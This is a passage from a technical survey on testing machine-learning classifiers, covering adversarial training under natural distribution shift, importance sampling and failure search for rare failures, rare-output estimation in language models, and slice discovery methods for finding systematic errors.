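A more direct approach is to make classifiers resist attacks and then measure how their natural errors change. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) did this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, using 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions, the largest scale at the time.

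More accurate models usually do better on shifted data too, so Taori and colleagues had to separate robustness from accuracy. They fitted a curve β to the ordinary models, which predicts a model's accuracy on the shifted data from its accuracy on the standard test. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats this prediction:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is the standard accuracy and acc₂ the accuracy on the shifted data. If ordinary models with 76% on the standard test usually get 64% on the new one, a model that gets 76% and 66% has an effective robustness of 2 points. They also measured relative robustness, which is simply how much accuracy on the shifted data rises or falls when one applies a technique to a given model. A useful technique should improve both.

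On ImageNetV2, which imitates the original ImageNet test, effective robustness had a correlation of −0.05 with resistance to attacks. This is only weak evidence against a shared cause, because standard accuracy predicted the ImageNetV2 results almost perfectly. Even the best models beat the prediction by only about 2 points, so there was hardly any variation left for resistance to attacks to explain.

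Tests on short videos were more informative. A model had to classify the worst of up to 21 neighbouring frames, which look nearly the same to people. Adversarially trained models beat their predicted accuracy by an average of 6.7 points on one video set and 4.9 on another, but they started from a lower accuracy. Adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 were still less accurate on these frames than ordinary ones, by 8.5 points on the first set and 0.7 on the second.

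The clearest gains were on ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. One adversarially trained network beat the prediction by 22.7 points and its ordinary counterpart by 5.7 points. The highest accuracy without extra training data, 57.8%, came from AdvProp, which trains on ordinary and adversarial images together but normalises the two kinds separately inside the network. A painting keeps an object's shape but replaces its fine texture, so it makes sense that a network that relies less on delicate patterns would do better.

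More recent evidence comes from sound. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, trained networks on recordings aimed at particular birds and tested them on recordings from unattended microphones, which also picked up wind, insects and several birds at once. Adversarial training raised the mean average precision over seven test sets (on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.38 to 0.41 for one network and from 0.38 to 0.42 for the other. The biggest improvement, from 0.25 to 0.32, was on a set with heavy background noise, and gains tended to be larger where the test recordings differed more from the training data.

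Heinrich and colleagues trained the network on adversarial sounds and also disturbed its parameters during training. Their comparison removed both at once, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the adversarial sounds. The trained networks coped better with wind and insects but remained easy to attack. Stronger attacks, including some no larger than those used in training, still reduced their performance to less than 1% of its normal level.

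Put side by side, the changes in performance on natural data go both ways:

| Natural shift | Models | Change with adversarial training | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of several video frames, first set | ResNet-50 versions | −8.5 points | Taori and colleagues |
| Worst of several video frames, second set | ResNet-50 versions | −0.7 points | Taori and colleagues |
| Paintings and other renditions | One network | +5.7 points | Taori and colleagues |
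| Bird recordings | ConvNeXt | 0.38 to 0.41 | Heinrich and colleagues |
| Bird recordings | AudioProtoPNet | 0.38 to 0.42 | Heinrich and colleagues |

Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of both a ResNet-50 and CLIP on ImageNet-A, which counts against a shared cause. Taken together, the results suggest that adversarial and natural errors sometimes have the same cause. If they always did, one would expect gains nearly everywhere, but the gains on paintings and birdsong would be hard to explain if they never did.

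Of the techniques Taori and colleagues compared, only training on larger and more varied data helped with several natural shifts. It improved effective robustness by up to 29.1 points on ImageNet-R, but on ImageNetV2 at best it reduced the usual drop in accuracy from 8.6 points to 7.5. More data alone was not enough, since one network trained on 300 million images did slightly worse than predicted. Training on subsets of ImageNet, from half to a thirty-second of its images, changed accuracy but not effective robustness.

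### Which natural errors each explanation covers

Non-robust features could explain errors that appear when a camera, a compression program or an artist changes fine detail but leaves the objects recognisable. A successful attack with small changes is a reasonable warning sign of such errors, and adversarial training is worth trying against them. The tester still has to measure accuracy on the shifted images, because the classifier can lose more accuracy by giving up useful patterns than it gains from the training.

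Visible shortcuts, such as relying on the background, explain a different group of errors, like misclassifying a duck in a wood or a stingray on a shore. These errors share a general cause with adversarial ones, because training rewards any pattern that predicts the label. But pixel attacks mostly expose patterns other than these shortcuts, and defending against such attacks may make a classifier rely on the shortcuts more. Searching for errors by changing the background would be a better test for them.

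Superposition might explain some errors on cluttered scenes, where features that rarely appeared together in training do so. This explanation has the weakest evidence, because it rests on arithmetic and toy networks. The argument from noise covers errors caused by random disturbances that are roughly independent from pixel to pixel, such as the grain in a dark photograph.

Many natural errors fit none of these explanations. A classifier trained on the German benchmark's daytime road signs may fail at night because its training data doesn't show what signs look like under headlights. Altering daytime photographs by a few grey levels per pixel won't add that information. It also won't help with objects outside the classifier's classes or with wrong labels in the training set. Correcting the error on the overexposed right-of-way sign may require a better camera.

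## Searching for rare failures among realistic inputs

A tester can search for failures among the inputs that the deployment distribution can produce, instead of altering pixels. Any failure found this way could also occur without an adversary. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) measured how much faster such a search can find failures than random testing. They tested simulated agents that drive a car or keep a body standing, so their figures don't apply directly to classifiers of photographs.

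### What random testing costs

If a system fails on a share ε of its inputs, the chance that n random trials reveal no failure is

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ e^(−εn).

If a system fails with probability ε on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures is about 37% after 1/ε trials and 5% after 3/ε. To be 95% sure that the failure rate is below ε, a tester therefore needs about 3/ε trials without a failure. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The company would have to test-drive at least 100 million miles, and about 300 million for 95% confidence.

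Measuring a failure rate takes even more trials than checking that it is low. The standard error of a measured rate p after n trials is √(p(1 − p)/n), so reducing this error to a tenth of p takes about 100/p trials. For a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, that is ten million trials, as Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*.

The simulated agents already had this problem. The typical standing agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes (an episode is one run of the simulation). To have a 95% chance of seeing it fall at least once, testers would have needed over 300,000 episodes, more than the agent was trained on.

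### Failure search

Failure search means choosing test inputs so as to find an error with as few trials as possible. In the driving task, an input x is the shape of a race track, and the agent fails if it hits a wall. In the humanoid task, x is a starting pose, and the agent fails if the body falls over. Chance also plays a part, so the same x can end either way. Let P be the distribution of starting conditions and

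f*(x) = the probability of failure when an episode starts from x.

A tester who knew f* would simply run the agent from the worst x again and again. Uesato and colleagues instead trained a network f, the failure predictor, to estimate f*. Computing f is much cheaper than running an episode, so they searched like this:

1. Draw 1,000 tracks, or 10,000 poses, at random from P.
2. Compute f for each of them without running the agent.
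3. Run the agent from the one with the highest f.
4. If it doesn't fail, start again with a new draw.

P can produce every failure found this way, but the tested inputs are not typical of P because each is the most suspect of a thousand or more inputs.

Drawing candidates at random also gives some protection against mistakes in the predictor f. A program that maximised f over all possible inputs might find one where f is badly wrong, which would be an adversarial example for f. Such errors were not yet a problem at the scale of these experiments, where drawing ten times as many candidates per round made the search faster on both tasks.

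### A predictor trained on weaker versions

A predictor needs examples of failure, and 300,000 episodes with the fully trained humanoid agent would supply only about three. Earlier versions of the agent failed far more often, so Uesato and colleagues trained the predictor on episodes already recorded during the agent's training. They left out the earliest episodes, in which the agent failed very often. The predictor received the starting condition, the stage of training, and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions.

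To see why this can work, suppose that

f*(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ),

where g(x) is the difficulty of the starting condition and h(θ) is the weakness of version θ. A version that fails 100 times as often supplies 100 times as many examples for learning g. The predictor may still be wrong about h for the finished agent, but that doesn't matter for the search, because h multiplies every candidate's score by the same number and leaves their order unchanged.

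The table shows the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure, as the median over five agents:

| Task | Random testing | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

The median speed-up was 198 times for driving and 3,100 times for the humanoid. Measured in hours, including the time spent training the predictor, the search was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

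Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the finished agent from the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure for the median humanoid agent. It found no failures for one of the five agents, although that agent still failed from other poses.

It's unclear whether a classifier's earlier versions would be as good a guide. Encouragingly, accurate ImageNet models mostly make mistakes that weaker ones make too.

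### From failures to a failure rate

An agent that fails within 33 chosen episodes may still fail only once in 110,000 ordinary ones. Risk estimation, which means estimating how often a system will fail on its deployment distribution, therefore needs a correction for the way the tester chose the inputs. Importance sampling provides one. The tester draws inputs from a different distribution Q and counts each failure not as 1 but as

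w(x) = P(x) / Q(x).

Suppose that 1% of starting conditions are hard, that the agent fails in 1% of its runs from these, and that it never fails from the rest. Its failure rate is

p = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

so random testing finds one failure per 10,000 trials. Now let the tester draw a hard condition half the time. The chance of failure per trial rises to 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, or one failure per 200 trials. Hard conditions are now 50 times as common as in ordinary use, so each failure gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The average per trial is

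0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001,

which is the true rate. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test is correct. This holds for any Q that gives some chance to every input that can fail, because Q cancels:

Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · f*(x) = Σ P(x) · f*(x) = p.

Importance sampling also makes the estimate much more precise. In 10,000 random trials, the tester expects one failure, and the standard error is as large as the failure rate. Importance sampling raises the expected number of failures to 50 and reduces the standard error to about 14% of the rate. Random testing would need about 50 times as many trials to match that precision.

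### The best distribution to draw from

In the example, the tester could have done better still by drawing only hard conditions. More generally, the variance of the estimate per trial is

Σ P(x)² f*(x) / Q(x) − p²,

and Uesato and colleagues prove that it is smallest when Q(x) is proportional to P(x)·√f*(x). If the agent fails 1% of the time from one condition and 0.01% of the time from another that is equally common, the tester should draw the first condition ten times as often, not a hundred times.

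The answer is simpler for a deterministic classifier, which always gives the same label to the same image. Then f*(x) is 1 for every x in the error set E and 0 everywhere else, and the ideal distribution is

Q*(x) = P(x) / P(E) for x in E, and 0 otherwise.

Q* is the deployment distribution restricted to the error set. Every draw from it is an error with weight P(x)/Q*(x) = P(E), so a single trial gives the exact error rate. But a tester who could calculate that weight would already know the error rate. A tester can draw from Q* by trying random inputs and keeping the errors, as in the test set attack, but each draw then takes 1/P(E) trials on average.

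Still, Q* is a useful standard for judging a search because, unlike a gradient attack, it yields each kind of error in the same proportion as ordinary use does.

Uesato and colleagues approximated the ideal distribution for their agents by drawing x from P and keeping it with probability √f(x). The weight is Z/√f(x), where Z is the average of √f over P. The density of P cancels out of the weight, so the tester needs samples from P but not a formula for its density.

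They counted how many episodes it took until 95% of estimates were within a factor of three of the true rate:

| Task | Random testing | With the failure predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

These gains are far smaller than those for failure search, because an estimate has to include every kind of failure that contributes much to the total, while a search can stop at the first failure, even if it only looks at one kind.

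The gains were large enough to help choose between agents. Random testing found no failures in 36 of 50 versions of a humanoid agent, so it couldn't rank those 36. With the predictor, the team picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would be expected to pick.

### When the search misses a region

Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate if the predictor overlooks some failures. In the example above, suppose that the agent also fails every time from 1 in 10,000 of the starting conditions that the tester believes are easy. The true failure rate is then about 0.0002. In a test of 1,000 trials, the tester has only about a 5% chance of drawing one of these conditions. Without one, the estimate will be near 0.0001, half the true rate. If the tester draws one, its weight is 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, and that single failure raises the estimate to about 0.002,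 ten times the true rate. The estimate is still right on average, but a tester who runs the test once will probably be falsely reassured.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports this pattern in language models. Where sampling covered the failures least well, the estimates were far below the true count, or far above it when a single rare failure happened to appear in the sample.

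Uesato and colleagues give two reasons not to worry too much. A predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates the chance of failure, so it is less likely to miss a dangerous condition. The tester can also run random testing alongside and use its estimate if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing. But neither helps much with a failure that is unlike those of earlier versions and too rare for random testing to find. They admit that their method is insufficient if the finished agent fails in entirely new ways. They could check their estimates against up to 20 million random episodes, which nobody could do with a real car.

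### Classifiers and the cost of labels

Each episode with a simulated agent takes a lot of computation, but the simulator automatically records whether the agent failed. With classifiers, most of the effort goes into finding out which answers are wrong, because a computer can classify a million photographs quickly but somebody has to label them. The same mathematics helps to decide which inputs are worth labelling.

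In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) sample inputs from a pool of real, unlabelled ones, in proportion to the loss they expect the classifier to have on each. This favours harder inputs, so they reweight the results to remove the bias. They generally advise against using the classifier's own uncertainty to choose inputs, because it can't reveal where the classifier is confidently wrong. Inputs on which a separately trained model disagrees with the classifier are good places to look for failures.

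More recent measurements come from Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. They drew inputs according to scores such as the classifier's uncertainty, either from the whole pool or separately within groups of similar inputs. The last two columns show how many times smaller the mean squared error of the estimate was than with random labelling:

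| Data | Classifier's error rate | Labels | Whole pool | Within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary records | 0.44% | 500 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| MNIST digits | 0.99% | 100 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Breast cancer records | 2.46% | 50 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 18.83% | 200 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Labelling 500 randomly chosen proprietary records would be expected to find only about two errors, which left a lot of room to improve on random labelling. Errors on CIFAR-10 were common enough for random labelling to work fairly well. On the breast cancer records, the scores were a poor guide to errors, and importance sampling over the whole pool did slightly worse than random labelling.

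These are more modest gains than those for the simulated agents, but they are better evidence about classifiers. They also depend on correct labels. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which uses a language model as the labeller, gives a formula for the effect of its mistakes. If the true rate is θ, and the labeller recognises a share r of real violations but also flags a share s of harmless items, the measured rate is

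rθ + s(1 − θ).

For θ = 0.1%, r = 90% and s = 1%, this is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. Clever sampling doesn't correct these mistakes. The same arithmetic applies to a classifier that is wrong less often than the people or programs checking it.

### Reaching a rare failure in steps

A tester can avoid labelling new inputs by counting any change of answer near an image with a known label as a failure. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate how often this happens with a method called multilevel splitting. For each input, they subtract the classifier's score for the right label from its score for the best wrong one, so the difference is positive when the classifier errs. The program draws many inputs and keeps the tenth with the largest differences. It then copies these and moves the copies at random, without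 letting their differences fall below the lowest one kept. It repeats these steps until the inputs reach failure. If that takes nine rounds, each keeping a tenth, the probability of failure is about 0.1⁹, or one in a billion.

Much of the test used a small network that classifies whether two cars will collide. For 172 safety properties that the network was known to violate on some inputs, Webb and colleagues compared splitting with ten billion random samples. Random sampling missed violations of 8 properties, while splitting found violations of all 172 and took seconds instead of minutes.

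The method needs a score that rises as failure gets closer. Uesato and colleagues ruled out the method for their agents because they used only a yes-or-no signal of failure. Webb and colleagues applied it to images by sampling uniformly random changes to the pixels of one picture, so their results give the failure rate for that kind of noise, not for new photographs. They add that against a capable attacker, the distance to the nearest error may matter more than how common errors are, which is similar to Goodfellow's argument about volume.

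Searching through a generative model can reach a wider range of pictures. *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers* (2024) searches the model's internal variables to find where a classifier of corrupted digits performs poorly. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) applies importance sampling to such variables and tests the method on simulated racing and aircraft collision avoidance. Failure rates estimated this way apply to the generator's distribution, which may include night scenes too often, too rarely or not at all.

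### Driving simulation

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests a self-driving truck's commercial planning software in a simulator. Another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the search adds noise to the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position. In 2,000 runs with random noise, the truck never collided. At 95% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 670.

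Two guided searches did find collisions. One used reinforcement learning to choose the noise and caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 test runs. The other trained a diffusion model on the noise patterns that brought the vehicles closest together, and caused collisions in 3.1%. The diffusion model's lower rate is not necessarily a worse result, because its collisions were more varied and their noise was about as probable as that of ordinary random runs. The reinforcement-learning search mostly repeated one pattern of failure, with noise that was much less probable under the assumed distribution. Both searches had used 1,000 training runs before these tests.

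Neither percentage estimates how often the truck would crash, because Warner and colleagues did not reweight the collisions. They also assumed a bell-shaped distribution of sensor noise, meant as an upper limit on what a safety specification allows, instead of measuring the noise of a real sensor. Even a correct weighting would therefore give the failure rate for a hypothetical sensor. They judge that four of the nine collisions the diffusion model caused were physically unavoidable and five were the planner's fault.

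The review *From Research to Practice* (2026) discusses a method that learns the distribution of traffic scenarios from real data and then approaches rare failures in steps. Practitioners said they already use similar techniques, but that these work poorly when a scenario has many variables. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that report failure rates without evidence that they reflect real outcomes. It also notes that the number of failures found can mislead, since in one case only 4 of 52 were distinct.

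### Rare behaviour in language models

Much of the recent work on rare failures concerns language models, which answer so many queries that even a one-in-a-billion failure can occur often. These models are in some ways easier to test than image classifiers, because a tester can specify a distribution of texts exactly and, for some tasks, use a program to check the answers.

Kim and colleagues gave three models maths problems made from templates with changeable names and numbers. Failures clustered on a few values. In one template, 82% of one model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Importance sampling, which learned to draw such values more often, needed up to 156 times fewer trials than random testing to reach the same precision. The largest saving came from one model on one template, with a majority vote over 16 answers. The gain on the same template almost disappeared with a vote over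 4 answers. The gain was also small on a template where the model failed more often and less predictably.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that importance sampling needs examples of failure, so it is at least as hard as finding a failing input. They therefore also tried fitting a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolating it to unseen failures. On their small models, importance sampling was still more accurate. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that for the rarest outputs, a search through inputs often finds no examples and gives an estimate of zero. They apply multilevel splitting to the model's internal activity instead. Their method was usually more accurate than the best extrapolation method, but the extrapolation method tended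 to overestimate, which may be preferable when missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

A weaker version of the model can help here too, as it did for the simulated agents. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) change a model's parameters to make a rare output common, sample from the changed model, and reweight the results to estimate the output's original probability. For one family of outputs with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling, even counting the training. They hold the prompt fixed, so the estimate is the chance of a bad answer to that prompt and doesn't cover the variety of prompts in use.

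Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast failures that have not yet appeared in testing. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so every query has its own probability of producing a bad answer. The researchers measure these probabilities on a small test set and extrapolate from the highest ones. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁴, and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk in size from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75, and the method assumes it will shrink by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. That gives 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 0.6%, for the worst query in 10,000, and about 2% for the worst in 100,000.

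Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten worst queries in the test set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000 in tests of dangerous misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method doesn't transfer directly to a deterministic classifier, which is either always right or always wrong about a given photograph. A tester would have to extrapolate something else, such as the gap between the scores of the right and wrong labels.

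Jones and colleagues prefer extrapolation to optimised attacks for this purpose because attacks can find behaviour that is too rare to occur in use, and can miss other behaviour by searching in the wrong place. But their forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. They did not test what happens when people use the model for new purposes or when attackers adapt to it.

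## From single errors to systematic failures

A forecast of how often a system will fail doesn't explain which inputs cause the failures. To repair a classifier, a team needs to know what its errors have in common. A slice is a group of inputs that share a describable property, such as photographs of flies on flowers. A classifier has a systematic failure when it errs much more often on a slice than on comparable inputs outside it:

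A classifier f fails systematically on a set of inputs S if its error rate on S exceeds its error rate on inputs outside S by more than a threshold τ, when all the inputs compared have the same true label y. Formally, P(f(x) ≠ y | x in S) − P(f(x) ≠ y | x not in S) > τ, with both probabilities taken over inputs x whose true label is y. A single misclassified input is not enough to establish a systematic failure, because the definition compares error rates between groups of inputs.

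S is the slice, and τ is the smallest difference worth acting on. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used ten percentage points of accuracy for τ. *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) compares images within one class, as in the formula.

Comparing within a class prevents a false alarm when a slice contains more images of a difficult class. Suppose a classifier misreads 20% of huskies and 2% of other dogs, with or without snow. If huskies appear in half of the snowy photographs and a tenth of the rest, the classifier's error rate is 11% in snow and 3.8% elsewhere. The comparison group should also exclude the slice itself. If a slice makes up half of its class and has an error rate 20 points above the other half, it is only 10 points above the class average.

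### A description in place of an object

The search for such a slice has nearly the same form as Expectation Over Transformation, the method behind the printed turtle. EOT looks for an object x′ that maximises

E[log P(ŷ | t(x′))], for t drawn from T.

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, look for a description z that makes

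P(f(x) = ŷ), for x drawn from p(x | z, y),

much larger than it is for x drawn from p(x | y). Here p(x | y) is the distribution of all images of class y, and p(x | z, y) is the distribution of those that also fit the description. EOT averages over views of one object, and Wiles and colleagues average over all the pictures that fit one description. In both cases, a single lucky image counts for little.

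A program can adjust a texture by following a gradient, but it has to search for descriptions by proposing them and trying them out. A more important difference is that a description, unlike the turtle, can cover inputs that nobody designed, such as the photographs people often take of flies on flowers.

A description such as "a fly on a flower" can therefore account for many ordinary errors. Suppose 30% of the fly photographs sent to an app show a flower, and the classifier mislabels 4% of these and 0.5% of the others. Photographs with flowers then make up 77% of its errors on flies. The search provides the error rates, but the 30% has to come from the app's records.

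### Finding slices in existing data

Slice discovery is the search for such groups when nobody has recorded the relevant property. A hospital's files might give a patient's age, for example, but not whether the X-ray is blurred. Most methods go through some version of four steps:

1. *Embed.* Turn each test image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists.
2. *Cluster by error.* Look for groups of neighbouring images that contain many errors.
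3. *Describe.* Put into words what the images in a group share.
4. *Verify.* Collect other images that fit the description and measure the error rate on them.

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, used the classifier's own last hidden layer as the embedding. Their program gives image i, with embedding xᵢ, the weight

kᵢ = max(1 − a‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0),

which is 1 at the centre μ and falls to zero further out. It adjusts μ and a to make the weighted average loss as large as possible. For pictures, the total weight has to stay above 2% of the dataset, because otherwise the spotlight would shrink onto the single worst image.

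On ImageNet, the spotlights picked out photographs of people at work, tools, and green plants that often hid an animal. Sorting inputs by loss was less helpful. In a set of Amazon reviews, those with the highest losses were almost all mislabeled, whereas a spotlight picked out reviews in Spanish, which a model trained on English consistently classified as negative.

Domino uses an embedding from CLIP or a similar model, which places pictures and texts in the same space. It finds groups S₁, S₂ and so on by maximising a total that Liu and colleagues write as

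Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(uᵢ | Sⱼ) · [P(yᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)]^γ,

where uᵢ is the image's embedding, yᵢ its true label and ŷᵢ the classifier's answer. With γ = 0, the program would group pictures purely by their content. A larger γ favours groups whose members also share a label and an answer, such as flies that the classifier called bees. Domino then describes each group with the text whose embedding fits it best.

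Nobody has a complete list of a real model's failures, so Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases with planted failures, using photographs, X-rays and brain recordings. In each case, a known slice of the data was rare in training, had many wrong labels, or broke a misleading correlation. Domino, the best method available, found 36% of the planted slices, 12 points more than earlier methods.

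### Methods from late 2025 and 2026

Embeddings tend to reflect the main object in a picture more than its surroundings. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) assume that an embedding is roughly the sum of a part for the object and a part for the setting, so they subtract the average embedding of each class and cluster what remains. They have a language model describe ten images from each cluster. They also compare the classifier's accuracy across the clusters, which they form without using its errors.

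One test of the method used 887 photographs of dogs, whose breeds a classifier named correctly 90% of the time. The method found nine clusters, including puppies, dogs on furniture and dogs at shows, though 53% of the photographs belonged to none of them. Accuracy was lowest, at 71%, in a cluster of 14 photographs that the language model described as blurred, with cluttered backgrounds.

The method was less informative about military vehicles in frames from three videos of Ukraine, because the clusters largely matched the videos. Accuracy was only 44% in one cluster, but the automatic description didn't mention the poor picture quality. The vehicles also appeared in few settings, so each class average may have included the setting, and subtracting that average would have removed the information the method was meant to find. In the German road-sign benchmark, a cluster might likewise contain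 repeated images of one sign instead of images that share a condition.

X-rays often come with written reports and technical records, which can name a cause more directly than pixels. Liu and colleagues added both to Domino's embedding and planted three failures in chest X-ray classifiers. Their measure was Precision@10, the share of a slice's ten most typical images that belong to the planted failure. The last column gives the share among all errors, without any search for slices:

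| Planted failure | Images only | Images and metadata | Metadata only | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, misleading link with medical devices | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Enlarged heart, few side views in training | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Any abnormality, wrong labels on frontal views | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.67 |

The 0.91 is unsurprising, because the metadata record the direction of the view. The scores are also optimistic, because the program proposed up to five slices per test and Liu and colleagues reported the one that best matched the planted failure. An auditor who doesn't know the failure in advance couldn't make that choice. When the failure came from wrong labels, searching with images alone was no better than looking at all the errors together.

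A description that a separate language model writes afterwards may not match what the classifier relied on. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, avoid this by using concept bottleneck models, which first score concepts such as "medium size" or "lake" and then compute the label from those scores alone. Their method keeps the concepts that most affect the answers on misclassified images. It clusters the images by their scores for these concepts and describes each cluster by the concepts that most determine which images belong to it.

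One cluster contained land birds that the model had labeled as water birds. The model had wrongly scored them as medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are water birds. Since it classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly, the background alone didn't explain the errors. In other clusters, the model scored the important concepts correctly but still gave the wrong label, typically because that combination of concepts was rare in training.

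The method needs this type of model and people or programs to label the concepts, and it can't describe a failure for which no concept exists. On Waterbirds, its Precision@10 was 0.83, compared with 0.62 for Domino on the same model. But *GH-ESD*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), reports a score of 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds using a different set-up. Published scores for these methods are evidently hard to compare across papers.

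Zhang and colleagues focused mainly on object detectors. A detector may find nine bicycles in a street and miss the tenth behind a pedestrian, and a score for the whole image would partly hide that miss. Their method starts with descriptions of likely difficulties instead of clusters. A language model generates these descriptions from general knowledge and from captions of the data. A second model scores how well each object fits each description, and a program keeps the description if errors become more common as the score rises. The program kept a description of dumpsters that look like trucks but rejected one of very distant cars, for which the errors showed no consistent trend.

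For object detection, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 21 kinds of failure that experts had identified. It had a Precision@10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best competing method. However, they had replaced all other model errors with correct answers. Real data also contain scattered errors, which would make the search harder.

They also used one slice, bicycles partly hidden by a person, to repair a detector. Retraining with extra weight on these images raised the average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 33.6 out of 100. Ordinary further training on bicycle images raised it only to 28.6.

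### What a model's own representation can hide

The Spotlight uses the classifier's last hidden layer to look for failures. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) object that networks learn during training to ignore irrelevant variation, so their representations often suppress the irregularities that make them fail.

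If blur erases the signs of fluid around a lung, the network's last layer might place blurred X-rays of ill patients among sharp X-rays of healthy ones. Checking the labels would reveal the errors, but nothing in the last layer would indicate that the misread X-rays were all blurred.

Halimi and colleagues therefore ignore the network and describe each X-ray by its mixture of coarse and fine detail. They use a Fourier transform to split each image into waves of different frequencies, average the strength of the waves at each frequency, and cluster the images by the shape of the resulting curve.

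Performance here is the chance that a classifier scores a random ill patient above a random healthy one. For detecting fluid around the lung in one public dataset, performance was 0.835 overall and between 0.82 and 0.86 in groups defined by age, sex or direction of view. In the worst group found from the curves, it was 0.645.

The objection is plausible, but this result doesn't establish it, because Halimi and colleagues did not compare their groups with clusters from the network's last layer. The 0.645 is also their score for a group that pools every cluster with fewer than ten images. Those images are all unusual, but perhaps not in the same way. In nine tests on datasets the classifier had not trained on, the pooled group did worse than average seven times and better twice.

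### Whether people draw the right conclusion

A slice is only useful if somebody can work out what it means. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues showed 15 computer science students slices of 20 photographs each, in which a network had often missed an object, such as a giraffe or broccoli. The students wrote descriptions of groups of images on which they thought the network did badly. Some slices came from Domino, some from another method called PlaneSpot, and some were random errors.

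Johnson and colleagues then collected up to 40 photographs that matched each hypothesis and measured the network's accuracy on them. They counted the hypothesis as correct if accuracy was more than 20 points below the class's usual level. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses:

| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
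| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The photographs came from the same test set the methods had searched, so new ones would have been a stricter test.

A slice that looked coherent was no more likely to lead to a correct hypothesis. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted the student's description, the hypothesis was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods pick out the errors within a group. Suppose a network misses 40 of 400 giraffes in the shade, and the same share of giraffes in the sun. A method that favours errors could return 20 of those 40 photographs. The slice would then contain only missed giraffes in the shade, although the network is no more likely to miss a giraffe in the shade than in the sun.

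Three students saw each slice, and all three gave the same explanation for only a quarter of the slices. For example, all three said that one slice showed broccoli on pizza. People who know the subject matter might do better, but they too would need to check their hypotheses.

People can also help during the search. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, by Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), a program repeatedly picks an online comment and asks a person whether it belongs to the slice. For one slice, 250 answers out of a possible 12,504 were enough to recognise members with 85.8% accuracy. The method requires somebody to have an idea of the slice already.

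### Slices that look bad by chance

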